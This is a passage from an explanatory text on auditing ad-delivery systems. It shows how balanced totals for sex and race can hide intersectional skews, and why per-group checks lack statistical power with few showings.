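Half the showings went to men and half to Black people, so the variance is zero on both measures, although Black women and white men hardly saw the ad. An engineer who understood how the model combines its features might think to look for this, but a reviewer with only the separate totals for sex and race can't find it. A regulator could also limit the variance for each combination of sex and race, but with two sexes and four racial categories, an ad with 300 showings would average fewer than 40 per group, often too few to distinguish a skew from chance.
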